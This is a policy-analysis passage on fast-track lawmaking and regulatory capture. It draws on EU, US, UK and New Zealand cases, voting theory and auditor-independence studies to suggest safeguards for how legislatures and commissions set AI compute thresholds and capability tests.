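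### Urgent proposals from the European Commission

The European Commission's own rules call for public consultation and an impact assessment before it proposes an important law. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) examines three cases in which the Commission skipped these steps because it considered the matter urgent. The cases concerned migrant smuggling, environmental conditions for farmers, and companies' duty to check for environmental and human rights harm.

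In the case on companies' duties, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from Friday evening to Saturday evening. They normally have ten working days, and usually at least 48 hours in urgent cases. The Commission couldn't explain how it had chosen the outsiders it consulted, most of whom came from industry.

The farming proposal followed large protests in 2024, some of them violent. The Commission consulted the four main farming organisations but no environmental groups. The proposal became law in 59 days, and the Commission published its evidence about seven months later.

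The Commission replied that its rules were not legally binding and that it had gathered enough evidence. It also pointed out that lawmakers had adopted the farming proposal without substantial changes. That might mean the proposal was sound, but lawmakers voted without having seen the evidence document.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration. The Commission had not defined urgency, and in two of the cases it had no written record of deciding to skip the usual steps. Anjinho did not judge the quality of the proposals, so her findings leave open whether the bad process produced bad law.

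The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June. By then the Commission had promised to record its reasons and had listed what could make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho thought this too vague to stop urgent lawmaking from becoming normal. The Commission also promised to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal, which would still have been too late for the farming law.

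### Two disputed laws

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on American companies' accounts after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. WorldCom disclosed its fraud on June 25, and 30 days later both chambers passed the final bill with only three votes against.

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known case against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2004) argues that research had already shown the act's requirements for running companies to be ill-conceived. These included independent audit committees and limits on the other services auditors could sell to their clients. In an election year, Congress listened to a few people with ready-made proposals, while the business groups whose views fitted the research better had lost all credibility in the scandals. Romano wanted the requirements to become optional.

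Others replied that Congress had been less hasty than this suggests. The Senate Banking Committee had held ten hearings before WorldCom's disclosure, and the scholars Robert Prentice and David Spence argued in 2007 that the research was more favourable to the act than Romano allowed. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), the broadest assessment of the act. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), they concluded that many of the dire consequences critics had predicted never occurred, but that it is hard to show that the act did more good than harm.

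Even after ten years and 120 papers, experts couldn't settle whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a hurried law, was a good one. Its most criticised cost comes from requiring auditors to check companies' internal financial controls, on which larger companies reported spending more than $4 million each in the first year. Much of that spending resulted from a detailed auditing standard, which a new regulator wrote more slowly, over the following two years and with public comment. The regulator replaced it with a simpler standard in 2007, and Congress exempted smaller companies from the audit requirement in 2010. Haste is easier to blame for the act's ban on company loans to executives. Senators added the ban on the floor in July 2002, and a fast track that forbade amendments would have kept it out.

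After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain's Parliament took a month to pass the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, which let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, considered the act's safeguards a model. The detention power lapsed unless Parliament renewed it each year, and a committee of senior politicians had to review the whole act within two years.

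That committee, under Lord Newton, reported in December 2003 and urged the government to replace the detention power quickly, but Parliament renewed the power the following spring. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that the power was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The government replaced it only after that ruling, with a bill it pushed through in 17 days because the old power was about to expire.

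The Newton committee had found the fault a year before the judges did, but the act only required Parliament to debate the committee's report. Parliament then had to hurry a second time because of the expiry date. The committee had also criticised the act for covering matters unrelated to terrorism. In 2008 the government used another of the act's powers to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank.

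### Slow drafting and fast voting

Delay can also do harm. Baker asked what people would have said to him if he had waited and a pit bull had killed another child. For an AI threshold, the effect of a short delay is fairly easy to estimate. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, drafters can make up for an extra month of scrutiny by proposing a figure about 14 percent lower. That adjustment is small compared with the benefit of catching a mistake, provided officials have an emergency power for a model that requires faster action.

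A legislature can also move scrutiny ahead of the vote. In June 2008 a British court ruling threatened many prosecutions that relied on anonymous witnesses. Parliament changed the law about six weeks later, after six hours of debate in the Commons. The Law Society still called it "an ideal model" of fast-tracking, because the government had consulted the society beforehand and the society believed its advice had made a difference, but JUSTICE, a legal charity, thought the law badly drafted and unnecessary.

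Rushed drafting seems to do more damage than rushed voting, though the evidence is only a handful of cases. The Commons rushed the Dangerous Dogs Bill through in a night, but its drafting problems survived even though the Lords gave it their usual time. The Commission's weekend consultation was also a drafting failure. Slow drafting can fail too. The Pentagon spent two and a half years preparing its 2005 base-closure list and still got the costs badly wrong.

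A fast track shortens only the vote. The proposal may have taken a year or a weekend to write. Because members can't amend it, good drafting matters more than for an ordinary bill. The statute should therefore start the voting deadlines only after the proposal and its evidence have been public for a fixed time.

### Safeguards for a new threshold or test

Legislatures most often require the government to publish its reasons for fast-tracking a bill. The Lords committee proposed eight questions for ministers to answer when they want to do this, including why speed is necessary, what justifies hurrying each part, whether existing law would do, and what chance outsiders have had to influence the policy. The government agreed in January 2010 to explain and justify such requests, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). Ministers don't always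 answer fully. In a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament, Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained that the notes to a fast-tracked bill had left two questions unanswered, including whether the bill would expire.

New Zealand offers a rough test of whether having to give reasons restrains a government. Since 2011, ministers have had to explain "with some particularity" why they need urgency, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Parliament rule changes follow study on Urgency*. The counts below are from the public broadcaster RNZ (2025).

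| Parliament | Bills introduced | Bills that skipped committee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | 231 | 27 | 12% |
| 2011–2014 | 138 | 11 | 8% |
| 2014–2017 | 156 | 16 | 10% |
| 2017–2020 | 194 | 18 | 9% |
| 2020–2023 | 191 | 29 | 15% |
| 2023 to July 2025 | 142 | 30 | 21% |

The share fell at first, then rose well above its old level. The pandemic may explain some of the increase after 2020, but it hardly explains the latest figure. A government with a majority can apparently give its reasons and proceed anyway. Transparency International New Zealand's *Time to Raise the Bar* therefore proposes that the Speaker refuse to let a bill skip committee unless the government shows a genuine need. Parliament rejected a similar idea in 2011 because it would make the Speaker's role more political.

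An AI law could let members object to any resolution that lacked published reasons, not only to one that loosened the rules. For a threshold, the reasons should include the models tested, the compute each one used, the assumed rate of efficiency gains with its margin of error, and the models that the new figure would bring under the rules or free from them. For a test, they should include how often it misses a dangerous model and how often it flags a harmless one. Only reviewers with clearance should see the test questions, because publishing them would let developers train their models to pass.

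The evidence for minimum notice comes mostly from cases without it, such as the Commission's weekend consultation. Three weeks' notice of a new threshold would lengthen an 86-day fast track to 107 days, and the compute needed for the ability would fall by about another 10 percent in those three weeks. A new test needs longer notice, perhaps two months, so that independent laboratories can try it on models whose abilities they already know.

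Expiry dates have a mixed record. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) points out that they help governments pass controversial laws by reassuring critics, which is useful but also lowers resistance to a bad law. Britain's "temporary" terrorism act of 1974 was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament renewed it repeatedly after short debates and in 2000 moved many of its provisions into a permanent law. The Banking (Special Provisions) Act of 2008 turned out better. Parliament passed it in three days during the financial crisis, and before it expired the government introduced a full replacement, which spent almost three months in the Lords alone.

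The difference was probably that the banking law needed a new bill, while a short vote was enough to renew the terrorism law. An emergency change to an AI threshold could skip the notice period, but it should likewise end unless Congress approves a new proposal with updated evidence and full notice. Expiry suits a new test particularly well because the testing centre can run it beside the old one for a year, so the old test is still in use if Congress lets the new one lapse.

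Reviews find mistakes, as the Newton committee did, but somebody has to act on them. The Lords committee wanted every fast-tracked law reviewed, ideally within a year and within two years at most. Two years is too long for a compute threshold. JUSTICE's suggestion of six months would suit AI better, since if the right threshold falls sixfold a year, the one in law would by then be only about two and a half times too high. Reviewers from outside the testing centre should count the models on the wrong side of the threshold and compare test results with what the models did after release. If they recommend a different figure or test, Congress should hold a separate fast-track vote on it.

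## Who controls the proposal: capture of commissions and agencies

Careful drafting and long notice help only if the people who write a proposal are trying to get it right. When members can't amend a proposal, they must choose between it and the existing rule, so whoever writes it can get more than the members would have agreed to if they had written it themselves.

### How much a proposer can get

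Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed control of the proposal in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Suppose a chamber has five members, whose preferred compute thresholds are 10^23, 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations. The current threshold is 10^26. Given two thresholds, each member prefers the one closer to their own, measured in factors of ten.

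If members could offer amendments, the chamber would settle on 10^25. The median member, who has two colleagues on each side, prefers that figure, and no other can beat it in a straight vote. In an up-or-down vote, the median member accepts any figure between 10^24 and 10^26, because all of them are closer to 10^25 than 10^26 is. The two members who want lower thresholds also vote yes, so the proposal passes by three votes to two.

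| Figure the proposer wants | What the proposer sends | Threshold after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | A figure just above 10^24 | Just above 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | Nothing, because an increase would fail | 10^26 |

The strictest and loosest results are almost a hundredfold apart, though the members and their opinions are the same in every row.

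The proposer's power grows as the rule goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then after about 15 months members who want to cover the same abilities will prefer a threshold ten times lower. The median member now wants 10^24, but the threshold is still 10^26, so that member will accept anything between 10^22 and 10^26. A proposer who wants a strict rule could then lower the threshold almost ten-thousandfold in one vote. Frequent votes and a limit on how far one resolution can move the threshold both reduce this power.

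Letting a proposal take effect unless Congress rejects it gives the proposer even more power. If the president supports the proposal, opponents need two thirds to override a veto, or four of the five members in the original example. The strict proposer therefore needs only the two members who want the lowest thresholds, and can get the full 10^23.

Romer and Rosenthal later tested the theory on school budgets in Oregon, where a local board proposed a budget and voters could only accept or reject it. If voters kept refusing, spending fell back to a figure set by an old formula. Where that figure was too low to keep the schools open, boards got larger budgets.

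The model assumes that the proposer makes a final offer, but members can sometimes bargain before the vote. The agreement that replaced NAFTA originally gave makers of biologic drugs ten years of protection from cheaper copies. House Democrats objected, and negotiators removed the clause in December 2019, before the fast-track vote. The threat to reject the agreement worked because the Trump administration wanted the agreement more than the clause. The same threat wouldn't work on a proposer who is happy with the current rule. An official who wants a looser AI threshold can propose nothing, because better algorithms will let developers train equally capable models with less compute and stay under the existing threshold.

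### Did politics decide which bases closed?

Before Congress used commissions to close military bases, having a representative on a military committee helped protect a base. *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (Twight, 1989) cites political scientist Douglas Arnold's study of Army and Air Force decisions from 1952 to 1974. Arnold found that bases without a representative on these committees were more than twice as likely to close, even after he allowed for their size.

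Members of Congress were still protecting bases in the late 1980s. The Army proposed closing a laboratory in Watertown, Massachusetts, then withdrew the request, citing mistakes in its data. A Pentagon official said in an interview that the real reason was pressure from the state's legislators. When the Air Force named Mather Air Force Base in California as a candidate for closure, Congress barred it from spending money even to study the idea. The 1988 commission put both sites on its list, and both closed.

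Presidents also favoured some districts over others. In January 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed a list of base closures without a commission. Kriner and Reeves's *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures* (2015) compared congressional districts and found that Cheney's list was more likely to include bases in districts with Democratic representatives and in states safe for one party. Their book, *The Particularistic President*, reports no such favouritism in the list that the Pentagon sent to the new commission in 1991. Cheney was in charge both times, but in 1991 he knew that GAO and the commission would check his reasons. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the procedure made the difference.

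Democrats still complained about the 1991 list. The Los Angeles Times' *Not Playing Politics in Base Closings, Cheney Tells Panel* reported that, according to House committee analysts, about 70 percent of the job losses would fall in Democratic districts. But Democrats held 61 percent of House seats, and the 70 percent figure doesn't account for where the surplus bases were.

*The impact of political factors on military base closures* (Beaulier, Hall and Lynch, 2011) found no evidence of political influence in the 2005 round. But a regression covering all five rounds linked seniority and seats on the armed services committees to which bases the Pentagon realigned. That regression tested 22 possible influences, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance. A modest bias would also be hard to detect in the studies that found no influence, because each round closed only a few dozen major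 bases.

Communities were paying lobbyists and consultants millions of dollars before the 2005 base-closure round, according to Government Executive's *Lobbyists work base-closing issue; effectiveness unclear* (2005), but defence analysts doubted that the money made much difference. One reason may be that the lobbying cancelled out, because a community that saved its own base made another's more likely to close. AI companies that want a threshold raised can all win, so an AI commission would probably face more one-sided pressure than the base-closure commissions did.

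### Who advises on trade agreements

The Trade Act of 1974, which created the fast track for trade agreements, also gave industry a formal role in drafting them. It set up advisory committees that the president's negotiators must consult. Some represent labour, the environment or state governments, but most deal with particular industries. The Washington Post counted 566 advisers in 2014 and found that 85 percent represented companies or trade groups.

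Advisers with security clearance can read American proposals during trade talks, but the public can't. In 2012 Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate's trade subcommittee, complained that companies such as Halliburton and Comcast knew more about the Trans-Pacific Partnership than most of Congress. After the talks, the advisers' committees report on whether the agreement serves their industries and the country. By then the advisers have been commenting on drafts for years, and members of Congress can only vote yes or no.

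Federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", but courts have not enforced this consistently. In 1999 a federal court in Seattle ordered the government to put an environmental representative on two committees for the timber and paper industries. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to require a public health representative, because the law gave judges no standard for measuring balance. Legislators who want particular interests represented on an AI commission should therefore reserve a seat for each one in the law.

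It is harder to establish how much the advisers change the agreements. *Lobbying for Globalisation*, by the economists Michael Blanga-Gubbay, Paola Conconi and Mathieu Parenti, comes closest. It uses companies' lobbying reports to identify who lobbies on trade agreements and on which side. Large multinationals dominated the lobbying, nearly always supported the agreements, and spent more on those from which they stood to gain more. However, the study covers paid lobbying, not committee seats. Companies that care most about an agreement are also the most likely to seek a seat, so a clause that favours a committee's members doesn't prove that the committee obtained it.

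Agencies hear mostly from industry as well. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Companies had far more contact with the agency than public interest groups did, especially before it published a proposal. Public comment comes too late to correct this imbalance because the agency has already settled most of the text.

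### What AI companies know, and what they spend

Frontier developers are in an even stronger position than companies in most industries, because much of the evidence about their models is available only to them. A commission can't set a compute threshold without knowing how much compute today's models took to train. Public estimates were not a safe substitute. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models had usually been too high.

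The FRONTIER Act would give more of this evidence to the executive branch, but not to Congress. Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the largest developers would have to show their licensed verifiers unredacted records, and the verifiers would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. Congress would get a yearly summary of safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. If the department then proposed a new threshold, members of Congress would have little evidence to check it against. A commission should have a legal right to the verifiers' full reports.

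The people who understand the evidence also move between the companies and the government. Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, became head of safety at the government's AI testing body in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Michael Kratsios was an executive at the AI company Scale AI before taking over the White House office that would choose which rules to repeal under the SANDBOX Act. None of this shows that anyone did a favour for an employer, but an official who may want a job at one of perhaps five companies has a reason not to offend them. A rule against hiring from industry, however, would exclude many of the people who know how to test a model.

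Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In early 2026 Meta committed $65 million to state elections through its own groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. Even if it raised $75 million, Leading the Future and Meta together would have had about two and a half times as much.

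Direct lobbying costs less. In 2025 Meta spent more than $26 million lobbying the federal government on AI and many other subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. This money could still influence a commission's members, because the politicians who appoint them have to win elections.

Some companies push for stricter rules, and critics call that capture too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge rests on a theory from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A large company can pay for audits and licences more easily than a new one can.

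The charge that Anthropic supports regulation to hold back competitors fits some proposals better than others. A licence for every advanced model would impose a fixed cost that is hardest on newcomers. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, so it protects incumbents much less. Anthropic's position on the compute threshold would be a better test of the charge than its general support for regulation. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a lower threshold would put more of them under the rules. The charge would look much stronger if Anthropic defended a threshold that left out its efficient models than if it argued for a lower one. Whatever Anthropic's motives are, a commission should check its evidence as carefully as Meta's.

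### Whom the president can dismiss

Congress has traditionally protected commissions by forbidding presidents to dismiss members without a good reason. In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, on the grounds that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

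In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the same commission.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other boards have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that if a commission has executive power, the president can now probably fire its members without cause. Executive power includes making binding rules for companies, deciding cases against them and suing them in court. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of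 the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not have.

An AI commission that only drafts proposals for Congress has a better chance of independence. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. It cited a passage of *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 election-law case, that allowed a commission partly chosen by congressional leaders to investigate and inform, as a committee of Congress might. Congress could therefore probably appoint the members of an advisory AI commission and stop the president from firing them, though the Court declined to say exactly where executive power ends.

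If the commission's package took effect unless Congress rejected it, the commission would effectively be making rules for private companies. A president could then replace its members until they proposed the figure the president wanted. This risk is a serious argument for requiring Congress to approve each change, and drafters would have had less reason to consider it before June 2026.

The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, would have no such independence, because the bill does not protect the Under Secretary from dismissal. The Supreme Court left open whether presidents can directly fire officials appointed by a department head, but a president can usually get the Secretary to do it, because the president can fire the Secretary.

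Congress can still regulate how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members) or a supermajority vote that the president's party can't reach alone. Firing the other party's members would then leave the commission unable to act. The Federal Election Commission already works this way. It has six seats, at most three of them for one party, and needs four votes to act. It often deadlocks, and it lacked a quorum for most of September 2019 to December 2020, and again in 2025.

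A deadlocked AI commission would suit a president who wants looser rules, so the law needs another source of proposals if the commission deadlocks. The federal testing centre is a poor choice because it belongs to the Commerce Department. The Government Accountability Office might be better because it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head. It could recommend a figure for Congress to vote on, though it has never had a job quite like this and would need staff who can test models. Drafters should include this backup in the original law rather than leave it for a later one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that presidents would probably veto later attempts to reduce their power over agencies.

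### Defences against capture

Conflict-of-interest rules have the longest record, with mixed results. The Food and Drug Administration asks outside experts to vote on new drugs, and many have had financial ties to drug companies. In a 2006 study of 221 advisory meetings, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that excluding members with conflicts would have made many votes less favourable to the drug but would not have changed which side won. Genevieve Pham-Kanter found in 2014 that members with ties only to the drug's maker voted for the drug more often, while those with ties to several competitors showed no such bias. This suggests that, on an AI commission, a member with shares in one developer would be a greater risk than one who has worked for several.

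A broader ban can be hard to keep. The Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from federal advisory committees in 2010, and lobbyists who wanted to serve on the trade committees sued. In 2014, after an appeals court revived their case, the administration again allowed lobbyists to serve if they openly represented an industry.

Splitting appointments has a good record in base closures. The defense secretary alone chose the first commission, in 1988, and Lockwood notes that this round drew complaints of partisanship. In later rounds, the president, party leaders and the Senate shared the choice. After *Slaughter*, split appointments protect the minority only if the president can't fire the commissioners, so they now work best for an advisory commission.

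Publishing the evidence worked well in the same process. Outsiders could examine the Pentagon's figures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, and that openness probably explains much of the contrast between Cheney's two lists. An AI commission would have only part of this protection, because some of its evidence would be secret.

The best evidence on outside testers comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own environmental auditors, much as AI developers would under most American proposals. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These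 auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of that arrangement. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence. It must also disclose its funding and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The lead assessor must certify each report. A separate yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, similar to the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

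The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That gives verifiers a reason to report problems early. But the test is whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, which is very open to dispute, and proof that a model fails it may come only after a disaster.

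The bill's main weakness is that the developer still picks the verifier. Bullock thinks that under Illinois's audit law, only the possibility of later lawsuits would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. Federal licensing adds a second deterrent, but the market would be tiny. If six developers were large enough to need a verifier and three organisations had licences, each verifier would have about two clients and would lose half its income if one left. The department could instead assign the verifiers and pay them from fees on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so a second fee would not be a big change. Nobody has tried any of these rules on AI companies.

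A minority report with its own guaranteed vote is also untested, but the five-member example shows why it could help. Suppose the commission's majority proposes a threshold just above 10^24 and a minority proposes 10^25. Either would beat the current 10^26 in a vote, so the law needs a rule for choosing between them. If members first chose between the two proposals and then voted on whether to adopt the winner, the median member and the two who want looser rules would pick 10^25. The majority would lose most of what it had gained from controlling the proposal. This works only if someone in the minority is willing to propose a figure near the middle, which is another reason to stop a president from removing the minority altogether.
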